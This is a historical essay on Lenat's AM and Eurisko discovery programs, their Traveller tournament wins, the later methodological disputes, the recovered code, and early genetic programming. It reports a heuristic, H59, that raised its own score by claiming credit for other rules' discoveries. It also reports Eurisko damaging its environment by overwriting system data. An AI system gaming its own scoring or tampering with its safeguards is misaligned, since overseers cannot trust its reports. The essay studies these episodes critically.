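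Heuristics lacked this advantage. Each had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and each slot held a large block of Lisp, sometimes more than a page long. A small change to such a block usually produced a useless or harmful rule. AM's decline also fits this explanation. As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes stopped producing much of value.

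Lenat now had two possible explanations for AM's decline. One was that AM merely lacked heuristics, in which case a program that discovered them would solve the problem. The other was that AM had depended on short definitions, so somebody first had to find a notation in which good heuristics were short. Lenat did not consider this second remedy until 1979, but he came to think it was the more powerful one. This weakens the case for Eurisko as a model of general self-improvement, because people spent years creating the notation that let the program improve its rules, although Eurisko later helped extend it.

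### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored everything as units, which are named bundles of slots. A number, a weapon in a wargame and a heuristic were all units, and so was each kind of slot. To make the heuristics easier to change, Lenat and his colleagues looked for code that many heuristics shared. Many ended by printing a message, for instance, so the team created a slot for final messages and moved those commands into it. They repeated this until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics.

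The heuristic about loosening a test that nearly always fails had the following entries in Eurisko, among others.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of unit | Heuristic |
| Condition for true relevance | The test comes out true less than 5 percent as often as an average test |
| Resources required | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Task to add to the agenda | Find generalisations of the test |
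| Scores to change | Lower the test's Worth by 10 percent and raise that of its generalisations by 20 percent |
| Good example | Loosening "equal sets" into "sets of the same length" |
| Bad example | Loosening "equal sets" into "sets with the same first element" |
| Worth | 600 |

Worth was a score from 0 to 1000 for how useful something was. Eurisko kept one score for the thing a unit described and another for the unit itself. In a spaceship wargame, for example, the unit for energy guns began with both scores at 500. Simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to these guns, so the score for the guns fell to 100. The score for the unit fell to 400 because Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found nothing useful.

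Because heuristics and concepts had the same form, a single heuristic could apply to both. One heuristic lowered the Worth of anything that had always produced many worthless results, whether it was a mathematical operation or another heuristic.

Lenat found that because Eurisko had so many specialised slots, a new heuristic could be as short as one word. One slot recorded which concepts Eurisko had used to define a new one, and another listed the concepts that shared promising conjectures with it. The same names often appeared in both. For example, Eurisko defined primes using divisors, and primes also had interesting connections with division. A heuristic compared the two slots across many units and recorded the first as a special case of the second by adding one name to a list. After that, whenever Eurisko defined one concept using another, it looked for conjectures linking the two. AM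 had lacked this common-sense rule and kept trying to connect primes with addition.

### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three loops, one inside another. Each loop made a choice, acted on it and then reviewed the result.

The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games. Each topic had its own agenda, and Eurisko usually worked on a topic for some minutes, though occasionally for days. Lenat wanted it to persist because discoveries in a field often come in bursts. A program that left whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could also reorganise its agendas. It had a rule for splitting an agenda into about three if it grew to more than four times the average length.

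The middle loop chose a task from the current agenda. The reasons for a task could go out of date while it waited, so Eurisko recalculated the top task's rating before starting. If the rating had dropped below that of the second task, Eurisko put the first back in the list and checked the new top task. It could ignore the tasks further down because ratings almost never rose during the wait. After working on a task, Eurisko recorded how long it had taken and how many rules had succeeded. If the task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might make it possible. If one of those succeeded, the original task moved up the agenda.

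The inner loop chose a heuristic to apply to the task. Eurisko searched only those attached to the concept in question or to more general concepts above it, rather than the whole collection. A quick test eliminated most of the unsuitable heuristics, and a slower one checked whether a remaining heuristic applied. Eurisko then carried out the heuristic's instructions and recorded the time, the memory used and any new units. Other heuristics could use these records to select which rules to change.

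### How Eurisko learned from a bad change to H12

Lenat followed one such change from beginning to end. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been used successfully, so Eurisko added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda, and the task eventually reached the top.

Several heuristics applied to the task. One of them changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test to OR. This produced a new heuristic, H12′, whose quick test was easier to pass because only one condition had to be true.

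Lenat did not explain what H12 was for, but an invented example illustrates what went wrong. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 meet the first condition, 20 meet the second and 10 meet both. The original quick test lets through 10 tasks, and the slower test accepts 8 of them. With OR, the quick test lets through 40 tasks, so Eurisko has to run the slower test 30 more times to accept the same 8.

Eurisko's records showed this pattern: H12′ passed the quick test much more often but was never truly relevant any more often. Nor did the quick test take noticeably less time. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

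- Never replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the quick test of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

These rules were probably too sweeping, since a single failure cannot show that a change is always bad. Eurisko therefore gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded its performance. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

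Lenat had told a similar story a year earlier. In that story, Eurisko altered a heuristic for making specialised versions of things that were only occasionally useful. The altered heuristic should have stopped once Eurisko had chosen a slot to specialise, but it kept adding tasks and flooded the program with worthless concepts. Eurisko again deleted it and wrote a rule against replacing AND. Lenat described this rule as completely new, but said the program had built it from existing templates. The two stories may describe separate incidents. In both, Eurisko learned to edit its rules with fewer mistakes, which is a narrower skill than finding good ideas in a new field.

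The earlier paper also measured how much such lessons helped. When Eurisko applied the specialising heuristic to itself, it produced 298 new heuristics. Only 2 were potentially useful, while 287 either did the same thing in fewer situations or were so narrow that they would almost never apply. Another 4 had the same effect as the original, and 5 were harmful. Lenat's team then restarted the program after adding the four of its own heuristics that it had given the highest Worth, including the rule against replacing AND.

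The second run produced 39 new heuristics and took 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. It again found 2 that were potentially useful, along with 4 harmful ones. Lenat could prevent the harmful ones only by adding rules by hand. Eurisko had made its search much faster, but it did not find more good heuristics. In a seed AI, each round of gains would need to make further gains possible. This comparison covers a single round, which people set up by restarting the program.

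Eurisko sometimes improved a heuristic permanently. Lenat described one that generated many possibilities and took a lot of time. Eurisko applied this heuristic to itself and produced a version that ran only when plenty of processor time was available. The new version proved more useful. Its Worth rose as the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

### What Eurisko could change in practice

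Russell Greiner, who helped build the language in which Lenat wrote Eurisko, said in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) that essentially everything in the program was explicit and easy to modify. By contrast, AM could not examine or change the functions that ranked its tasks. Greiner added that users still made almost all the significant changes to Eurisko, but he expected it to start improving itself soon. Lenat's 1983 paper describes its progress by then.

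| Part of Eurisko | Could Eurisko change it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the field it was exploring | Yes | This was its ordinary work |
| Heuristics | Yes | Many variants were useless, but some were valuable |
| Kinds of slot | Yes | It defined about one new kind for every seven new heuristics |
| Agendas | Yes | It split long ones and merged short ones |
| Its own Lisp functions | Partly | About half had units describing them; changes brought occasional improvements and many bugs |
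| The control loops | In principle | Changes always caused bugs |
| A small protected core | No | Lenat closed it to the rest of the program |

Eurisko's changes to its own Lisp functions show why short pieces of code mattered. Lisp has two tests for sameness: EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko correctly conjectured that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL and began swapping them in its own code. Lenat reported that replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless and that most replacements of EQUAL with EQ were "downright bugs", although a few improved the program. Eurisko succeeded in changing programs only when they were stored as units, where each piece of code was short and its slot indicated what it was supposed to do.

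Lenat stored the control loops as units too, originally so that Eurisko could improve them, but every attempt introduced bugs. He blamed the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of how learning works. Storing the loops as units also let Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing, catch a quick test that had become slower than the full test, and detect some infinite loops by comparing running times with past records.

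This failure is strong evidence against treating Eurisko as a working seed AI. It could revise the heuristics that its control loops used, including heuristics for writing heuristics, but it could not reliably improve the loops themselves. Lenat's explanation suggests that permission to edit the loops or a more convenient format would not have been enough. To rewrite its control code safely, Eurisko would have needed to understand programs as its programmers did.

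One heuristic gained a very high Worth by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' results. Because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, they could also have changed any ordinary safeguard against this, so Lenat added a small protected core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

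## Eurisko's results, and the dispute over how much they showed

Eurisko could not improve its own control loops, but Lenat reported that it had found new designs and rules in several fields. Its most famous success came in a wargame competition run by other people, so this result, unlike most of the others, did not depend on Lenat's judgement of what counted as a discovery.

### The Traveller tournaments

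In Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player built a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. More than a hundred pages of rules covered armour, weapons, engines, fuel and crew. Each ship involved about 50 choices, typically with around ten options each, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Tactics mattered little in battle, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

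Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, from missiles and armour to the procedure for a battle. He also gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of resources, and believed that about twenty giant ships made the best possible fleet.

Eurisko altered the number, size and equipment of the ships and simulated battles between the resulting fleets. After each battle it compared the two sides and wrote several rules that could each explain the win. If the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour, one rule might favour more ships and another thicker armour. Eurisko first checked the rules against earlier battles. If both fit those battles, it could pit many thinly armoured ships against a few heavily armoured ones to see which rule was right.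 Its changes were random at first, but the rules it learned gradually narrowed them.

Some of Eurisko's best ideas came from accidents. In one simulation, a fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which the enemy could not hit, round after round. Eurisko made a rule of including one such ship. It then looked for a way to destroy an enemy's lifeboat, and came up with a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and a single huge accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glances off armour, but it is very easy to aim.

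The most general rule Eurisko found was to choose a design that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit. Of these, 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with dozens of small weapons and no big gun. Lenat took this fleet to the national tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981, where most of the other entrants brought about twenty large ships.

| Point in the battle | Opponent's ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
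|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After the second | 11 | 70 |
| After the fourth | 1 | 46 |
| After the fifth | 0 | not reported |

In the first exchange Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and sank five, but it lost only about a sixth of its ships, while the opponent lost a quarter. The second opponent worked out what would happen and resigned without firing a shot.

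Lenat's opponent in the final had also chosen heavy armour and few large weapons. Lenat pointed out that if the battle went badly for Eurisko's fleet, the rules allowed it to leave its unhittable ship in front, repair the others behind it and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Among other changes, they banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat about the second tournament, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week beforehand. Lenat said this would not have been enough time in the first year. Many of Eurisko's specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general rules still applied. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, it quickly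 designed a ship with practically no defences. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the 1981 design, and Eurisko won again. By Lenat's account, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

### How much of the victory belonged to Lenat

Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of processor time on the game by the time Lenat wrote his 1983 paper. He went through the results after about every 12 hours of running, usually in the morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. At that rate he would have reviewed its work about a hundred times.

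Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. The percentages were his impression, and he did not say how he arrived at them. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest, and removed faulty rules that would have wasted a lot of time before Eurisko corrected them.

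A seed AI would have to do this reviewing itself. Lenat did not describe a long run of the fleet designer without his reviews, so it is impossible to know whether its rules would have kept improving or accumulated mistakes.

The simulator may also have contributed more to Eurisko's success than the heuristics did. Johnson says Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles. They would fit into 1,300 hours at about eight minutes each, which is within Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. Most tournament battles between people took two to four hours, so no human player could have practised nearly this much. A much simpler program that changed fleets at random and kept the winners might also have discovered that many cheap armoured ships beat twenty expensive ones.

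Lenat thought random search was unlikely to succeed because there were far too many possible fleets. But the program only had to beat the other players, not find the best possible fleet, and Lenat observed that those players mostly designed their ships by analogy with real warfare. He gave no results for a simpler program using the same simulator, though that comparison would have been the obvious way to measure what the heuristics added. A similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, which also counts against Eurisko's uniqueness, because another player had apparently reached much of the same design without it.

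The 1982 win is better evidence of learning, because the rules Eurisko had found in one version of the game helped it in another. But the only such rule Lenat gave as an example was simple enough for a person to apply, and Lenat knew the rule himself.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" rather than fundamental principles of ship design. Under the rules, for instance, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them a crew of 101. The first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

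He did not think this made the win less legitimate, since his aim was to win the tournament. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because it searched with few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like. This is an advantage in a game whose rules fit into a few booklets. Outside such games, nobody can give a program a complete set of rules to search for loopholes, and common sense is much harder to do without.

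### Mathematics, programming and chips

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics, which covered most of what AM's 243 heuristics had done. In about 500 hours it considered another 1,000 concepts. The program scored about 200 of these as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. The 200 included 11 useful heuristics, or one for every 45 hours, and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

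One of Eurisko's new heuristics was that if an inverse function would be used even once, it was usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko produced this rule after it multiplied numbers quickly but took a long time to list every way of factorising one. The rule is sensible, and Lenat thought the program would have run better with it from the beginning, but it is about saving time rather than about numbers. He regretted that Eurisko had found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. People also improved some of the program's output. For example, Lenat replaced a correct but slow factorising method that Eurisko had discovered with a fast one.

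Lenat suggested that elementary mathematics had little left to find because so many great minds had already explored it. A later program makes this explanation less convincing. *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020) describes how Simon Colton, a doctoral student, set out in 1996 to reconstruct Lenat's work in a program called HR, which in the end had little in common with AM beyond its subject. One of his advisers told him to avoid number theory because people had studied it for thousands of years. Colton ignored the advice, and HR made a number of discoveries there. These were discoveries about numbers, not new heuristics, but they show that the field was not exhausted. Lenat's other suggestion, that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly, may be closer to the truth.

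Eurisko also experimented with Lisp, the language it was written in. Lenat had described 200 common Lisp functions to it, far fewer than he had planned. It swapped two tests for sameness, EQ and EQUAL, in its own code, and also tried running the faster EQ before EQUAL to save time. This worked, which surprised Lenat because EQUAL should already have been fast when its two inputs were the same object. The cause was a bug in the Xerox version of Lisp, which its maintainers then fixed. The discovery was small but useful, and its value did not depend on anyone's opinion of what was interesting. Eurisko's other experiments included overwriting the internal data of basic objects that the rest of the system relied on, which damaged the environment it was running in.

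Lenat thought the work on chip design had been quite successful. The aim was to find components for three-dimensional circuits, which stack components in layers. Eurisko put together regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out how current would flow through them and checked whether the result did anything useful. At first it worked at the level of individual charge carriers and quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the silicon diode. Lenat explained that these had short descriptions in the language his team had defined for it.

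James Gibbons, the Stanford professor advising the project, soon decided that this level was too detailed. He proposed describing devices by the paths along which they conduct, and expected that he could turn any interesting design into hardware himself. After this change, heuristics that favoured symmetry produced a simple device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once. Lenat's team used it as the basic building block of its designs. By Lenat's account, about one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets had. Not every discovery was practical. Johnson mentions a memory cell that, in Lenat's words, would be most efficient "on the surface of a Mobius strip", a band with a half-twist that has only one side.

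Lenat compared the program with random change only in a simulation of biological evolution. Eurisko detected which changes tended to occur together in successful animals, and made them together in later generations. One offspring got thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears all at once. Lenat wrote that the simulated animals hardly progressed under random mutation but progressed rapidly under the heuristics. The Traveller results lack this kind of test. However, he gave no figures for it in his main paper, and good combinations may be easier to find in a simplified world than in a real one.

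Lenat concluded that Eurisko did best in fields that people had hardly explored and that a computer could simulate. Traveller and chip design fitted these conditions most closely, and they were also the fields where it had found both valuable designs and useful new heuristics. He admitted that this reasoning was circular, because he had derived the conditions from the same successes and failures. He also wrote that a discovery program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might work out Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. Relying on simulators excludes much of what people use general intelligence for, since they often have to learn how something works before anyone can simulate it.

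### How H59 raised its own score

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat's team examined it with some excitement but could not at first see why it scored so well. They then found that whenever Eurisko made a high-scoring conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for discoveries it had not contributed to.

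Johnson wrote that the heuristic had "learned how to cheat", which makes H59 sound cleverer than it was. Eurisko had produced many rules, and its scoring system rewarded one that happened to interfere with the scores. H59 could do this without representing the idea of cheating. Lenat added the protected core of code to stop such interference.

In another experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating every heuristic written by a machine. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first the program eliminated.

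*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might keep inventing new concepts, treats Eurisko as an early attempt at a program that extends its own standards of judgement. It argues that AM and Eurisko made progress towards open-ended search but had no general way to invent new standards and check that they were sound. The contrast between H59 and the fleet designs supports this. A bad rule about armour would tend to lose simulated battles, however high its score, but H59 faced no comparable test. Eurisko relied on a person to notice that H59's success was false.

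### Yudkowsky's "record holder"

On 7 December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) called Eurisko "the current record holder in seed AI" in *EURISKO article obtained*, adding that it had held the record since 1982, "God help us all". He said he had obtained a copy of Lenat's paper *The Nature of Heuristics*, which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen. He wanted to know whether Eurisko's design contained any fundamental ideas that were missing from the secondhand accounts. He had not seen the source code, although he knew where to find a printout.

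So he had not yet read this paper when he named Eurisko in June 1999 as a rare example of software that improved with more computing power. He could find answers to only some of his questions in his new copy. Lenat wrote in 1983 that he had said little about Eurisko's architecture or results in his earlier papers on heuristics, including this one. Lenat described both more fully in the 1983 paper, the third in the same series.

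Yudkowsky's description may still have been accurate. Few programs of the time could modify the heuristics they used to modify heuristics, and a program can hold a record without coming close to general intelligence. But if the record had stood for 17 years while computers became enormously faster, either nobody had seriously tried to beat it or extra computing power had not been enough. Neither suggests that seed AI was progressing steadily towards it. Yudkowsky's remark "God help us all" indicates that he was not proud of the field's progress either. He also had his own explanation of why Eurisko had stalled, and believed a better design could avoid the problem.

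### The dispute over AM

Eurisko's reputation depended partly on AM's. If people had contributed more to AM's discoveries than Lenat's account suggested, readers had reason to be careful about his reports on Eurisko too.

In January 1981, before the first tournament, Lenat's Xerox colleague Bobrow told him that a draft of his paper on heuristics read like a funding proposal to the Pentagon's research agency. Bobrow wrote that it contained "so much advertising" that a reader could not tell exactly what the results were (Bobrow 1981, *Your Paper on Heuristics*).

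The best-known criticism is Ritchie and Hanna's *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984). They complained that AI researchers often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others with little to build on. Their example was AM, whose performance they granted was impressive but whose techniques they found "somewhat obscure". They had examined Lenat's thesis in detail to see how AM's rules worked in the actual code and where his description left steps out.

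Lenat conceded many of the details, including that AM's code contained about 150 rules and not the 243 listed in his thesis. He had combined several rules that worked together into single blocks of code. He also agreed that the passages the critics found obscure were central to how AM worked, since much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He thought the thesis had not been too sloppy, because the critics had been able to guess the missing details. But he strongly agreed with their general point, and wished they had used someone else's program to make it.

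A correct guess about what a rule did doesn't explain why the program succeeded. Lenat and Brown addressed that question in a paper that followed Ritchie and Hanna's in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They attributed AM's success largely to the close match between Lisp and mathematics, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such a program discovers. This was a considerable concession, since people had supplied the notation.

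In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, counted three explanations that Lenat had given over the years, alone or with others, for what such programs could and could not do. In his thesis, Lenat credited AM's heuristics and blamed its failure on the lack of new ones. Lenat and Brown emphasised the notation. In 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that the real limit was the lack of a huge stock of common-sense knowledge, which Lenat was by then trying to supply by hand in his Cyc project. Nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. Dietterich called AM a success because it had produced interesting and novel behaviour, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with experiments to find out why.

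His own hypothesis was that AM's ways of combining concepts led to so many interesting results that almost any search would have found them. If so, heuristics made the search faster but were not essential. He also claimed that AM very rarely altered the Lisp code of its concepts, so the choice of Lisp did not matter much. This directly contradicts Lenat's explanation.

Dietterich's evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had written a set of operations for combining concepts and applied them by brute force. The search rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several more, without changing the internal code of the starting concepts. This weakens the case that AM needed its heuristics to reach arithmetic, though Dietterich did not list prime numbers among the results. Shen also chose his operations after AM had shown where such a search could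 lead.

### Cyrano and the invention of numbers

Kenneth Haase, at MIT, tried to find out by rebuilding the programs. The first version of his program, Cyrano, closely followed Lenat's published descriptions of AM and Eurisko. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1987) uses this work to examine AM's most important step, from sets to numbers.

After AM loosened its test for equality into a test for equal size, a procedure called CANONIZE searched for a way to rewrite collections so that any two of the same size would become strictly equal. The method it found was to replace every element with the symbol T. A collection containing a cat and a dog became T, T, and so did one containing 3 and 7. Lenat named these collections of Ts "Numbers".

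Haase objected that the program had produced a token that a person could recognise as standing for, say, all collections with two elements, but had not formed the concept itself. Lenat conceded a related point in 1983, writing that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance because he had given it the idea of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once, which is a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

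AM's later work still has some value despite both points. Once AM had the collections of Ts, it could combine them, find patterns, and reach multiplication and the primes regardless of what Lenat called the collections. But its largest conceptual leap depended on Lenat's interpretation and on materials he had chosen.

In his other criticism, Haase explained why AM never made a second leap of this kind. CANONIZE could recognise only a few relationships that Lenat had built in, such as two lists differing in the order of their elements. The collections of Ts had no internal structure for CANONIZE to work on, so it was useful only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program needs "closure", the ability to build new concepts from those it has produced.

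In the new version of Cyrano, Haase replaced CANONIZE with a procedure that defined whole classes, such as all lists of five elements, in the same form as every other concept. He expected the program to eventually find patterns among these classes and reach ideas such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. By 1987 it had not done so, and he did not know how it should choose among the many classes it could define. Haase's work on Cyrano clarified why AM had stopped, but it did not reproduce Eurisko's victories or show that a program with closure would keep improving.

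Haase called Ritchie and Hanna's criticism careful and well thought out, though he suspected it partly reflected a theorist's impatience with experimenters. He also respected Lenat, whom he thought unusual among AI researchers for returning to a famous program to find out why it failed.

Few people remembered this work by 2009. That year, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, stated that as far as its author knew, nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results. This overlooked Haase, but the author was right that nobody had independently reproduced Eurisko's successes. He asked whether Eurisko's success might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioner. Lenat's regular reviews make the comparison reasonable, although he did not hide them.

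Yudkowsky had been looking for the code ten years earlier, but he now opposed the proposal and said he was glad the code remained unpublished. He feared that programs which modified themselves by trial and error could become powerful without becoming safe if people developed them far enough, though he did not claim that Eurisko itself was dangerous.

### The recovered source code

Lenat never released the code, and he later said he had not kept a copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame was reading Lenat's thesis, where Lenat had jokingly listed the files to take for anyone who wanted to "steal AM". *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts how White_Flame searched for those file names and found them in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive also held Eurisko and some files related to Traveller. A password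 had protected Lenat's files until his death.

Another programmer soon got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Xerox had used. Eurisko is now available online with short instructions, and it starts with a single command once loaded. The part that designed fleets took longer to appear. In 2024, *Eurisko lives*, a discussion on a forum for Traveller players, reported that the people working on the code had promised to release it later.

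*Executable Archaeology* (2026), a study of another early AI program, gives an idea of what researchers might learn. It describes the revival of the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed in the 1950s to prove theorems. Running the version published in 1956 drew attention to a limitation that is obvious in the code but easy to miss when reading about the program. It could find the steps of a proof and recognise that a proof existed, but could not assemble the proof and print it. The study also compared this version with a later one about ten times as long. Because versions of an old program can differ this much, results for one may not hold for another.

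A serious problem with Eurisko is that the recovered program may differ from the one that won the tournaments. Lenat ran the fleet designer on Xerox machines, and one of his later colleagues recalled that Lenat worked for years in a single saved copy of the computer's memory. Changes he made there would not necessarily have reached the files at Stanford, and the saved copy has probably disappeared.

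Nobody appears to have published a test of Lenat's main claims using the recovered code. Some would be fairly easy to test, but others depend on what he did at the time.

| Question | Could the recovered code answer it? |
|---|---|
| How did Eurisko's main loop work? | Yes, for the surviving version |
| Did AM often alter the Lisp code of its concepts, as Lenat believed, or rarely, as Dietterich claimed? | Yes, if AM runs and researchers count the changes |
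| How much did the heuristics help? | Yes, by running the program with and without them |
| Could a simpler search have designed a winning fleet? | Probably, if the battle simulator survives or someone rebuilds it from the published rules |
| Would Eurisko have improved without Lenat's reviews? | Partly, by letting the surviving version run alone |
| How much did Lenat contribute to the 1981 fleet? | No, unless records of the original runs survive |

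Records of the original runs would be especially useful because Eurisko noted who or what had created each unit. The unit for energy guns, for example, lists Lenat as its creator and gives the date 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. If a copy of the program's memory from that July were found, researchers could count how many of the winning rules Lenat had typed in and how many the heuristics had written. They would still not know which rules he had deleted, and they would have to check that no heuristic like H59 had added its name to rules it had not created.

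## Genetic programming and its claim to match human inventors

Genetic programming makes mostly random changes to a large population of programs at once, and an automatic test determines which programs survive. It does not use the regular reviews by Lenat that Eurisko relied on. The discoveries of AM and Eurisko often counted as interesting because Lenat thought they were. John Koza avoided this weakness by comparing many of his results with patents, which examiners had granted for reasons unrelated to AI.

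### Breeding programs

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea of genetic programming to Alan Turing, who in 1948 listed evolutionary search as one of three routes to machine intelligence. Turing did not imagine a population of candidates or anything like sexual recombination. John Holland added both in his work on genetic algorithms, published in 1975, and Koza applied Holland's method to computer programs.

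Koza usually represented a program as a tree. In the tree for x × (x + 1), the multiplication sign is at the top, with x on one branch and x + 1 on the other. A computer can replace any branch with a different one, and the result will still be a formula it can evaluate. Random changes to the text of an ordinary program usually produce something that does not run.

A run of genetic programming has five steps:

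1. The computer generates a population of random trees, using operations and inputs that a person has chosen.
2. It runs every program and gives it a score, called its fitness, for how well it does the task.
3. It picks programs for breeding, with a bias towards those that scored well.
4. It copies some of them unchanged, swaps branches between pairs of others (crossover), and sometimes alters a part at random (mutation).
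5. The results become the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2 until a program is good enough or time runs out.

For example, suppose the aim is a formula that gives 2, 6 and 12 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The allowed parts are x, the number 1, and the signs for adding, subtracting and multiplying. A population of four random formulas might look like this:

| Formula | Results for x = 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
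|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x + 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 14 |
| x − 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 17 |

The first two formulas have the lowest errors, so they are the most likely to be chosen as parents. Crossover might replace the second x in x × x with x + 1, giving x × (x + 1), which is exactly right. The x that was removed becomes the other child, and its error of 14 is worse than either parent's. Mutation might change x × x into x + x, which gives 2, 4 and 6 and has an error of 8, worse than that of x × x. Such failures do little harm because the next round of selection tends to remove them.

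A harder problem needs many lucky swaps instead of one, so Koza used much larger populations. In *Origin of the Patents* (MIT Technology Review, 2001), he described starting with about half a million random programs.

### Growing a filter from one wire

In 1996 Koza and three colleagues, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane, began using genetic programming to design electrical circuits. One of their tasks was to design a lowpass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. A stereo uses such a filter to send only the bass to the woofer.

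Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit. The instructions started from a very simple circuit, often a single wire, that Koza called the embryo. An instruction might insert a capacitor or an inductor, split a wire into two parallel branches, or connect two distant points. The computer carried out the instructions and wrote down the finished circuit as a table of components and connections, the format that engineers' simulation software reads.

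The simulator then calculated how the circuit would respond to signals of different frequencies. The requirements limited how much the output could vary among the frequencies the filter should pass, and set how much the filter had to weaken the others. A circuit scored better the closer it came to meeting these requirements. Nobody had to build or inspect a circuit during the run.

The best circuit in the first generation had only one capacitor that had any effect. It connected the signal wire to ground and diverted some of the unwanted high frequencies, which capacitors conduct more easily than low ones. By the end of the run, the best circuit was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had a capacitor leading to ground and an inductor in the signal's path to hold back high frequencies. George Campbell of the American telephone company AT&T had patented this kind of ladder in 1917, and the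 evolved circuit infringed his patent.

Koza noticed that runs in other fields also tended to start from a design with one or a few working parts. A random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors works only if all four are in suitable places and have compatible values, which rarely happens by chance. But a filter can improve one rung at a time, because one capacitor is already slightly better than none. Selection could do very little on a problem where half a solution was worth no more than nothing.

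### Eight ways to be human-competitive

Koza thought AI researchers spent too much time on toy problems that interested nobody outside their own groups. A page from his website, *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, therefore sets out eight criteria that are "at arms-length" from AI. A result counts as human-competitive if it meets any one of them on its merits, whether or not a machine produced it.

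| Criterion | What the result must do | Example that Koza listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Match or improve on a patented invention, or qualify for a new patent | A circuit that computes cubes, from a patent of 2000 |
| B | Equal or beat a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it appeared | A quantum algorithm that beats classical ones on a standard problem |
| C | Equal or beat a result in a database kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts | Patterns for detecting two families of proteins |
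| D | Deserve publication as new science, regardless of how it arose | A way to send information through a quantum gate that people had thought could not carry it |
| E | Equal or beat the latest human solution to an old problem on which people have made steady progress | A rule for the "majority problem", described below |
| F | Equal or beat something its field considered an achievement when it was first discovered | Parts of the filters that Otto Zobel patented in 1925 |
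| G | Solve a problem of indisputable difficulty | A circuit that steers a robot in the least possible time |
| H | Win a regulated contest against people or human-written programs, or hold its own in one | A program that plays simulated soccer |

Some of these criteria are much harder to meet than others. The majority problem calls for a rule that determines whether more cells in a row started as 0 or as 1, when each cell can respond only to the cells near it. Genetic programming evolved a rule that beat every rule people had written. According to Salon's *Software that writes software* (1999), it was the best in the world for about a year, until a similar evolutionary program found a better one.

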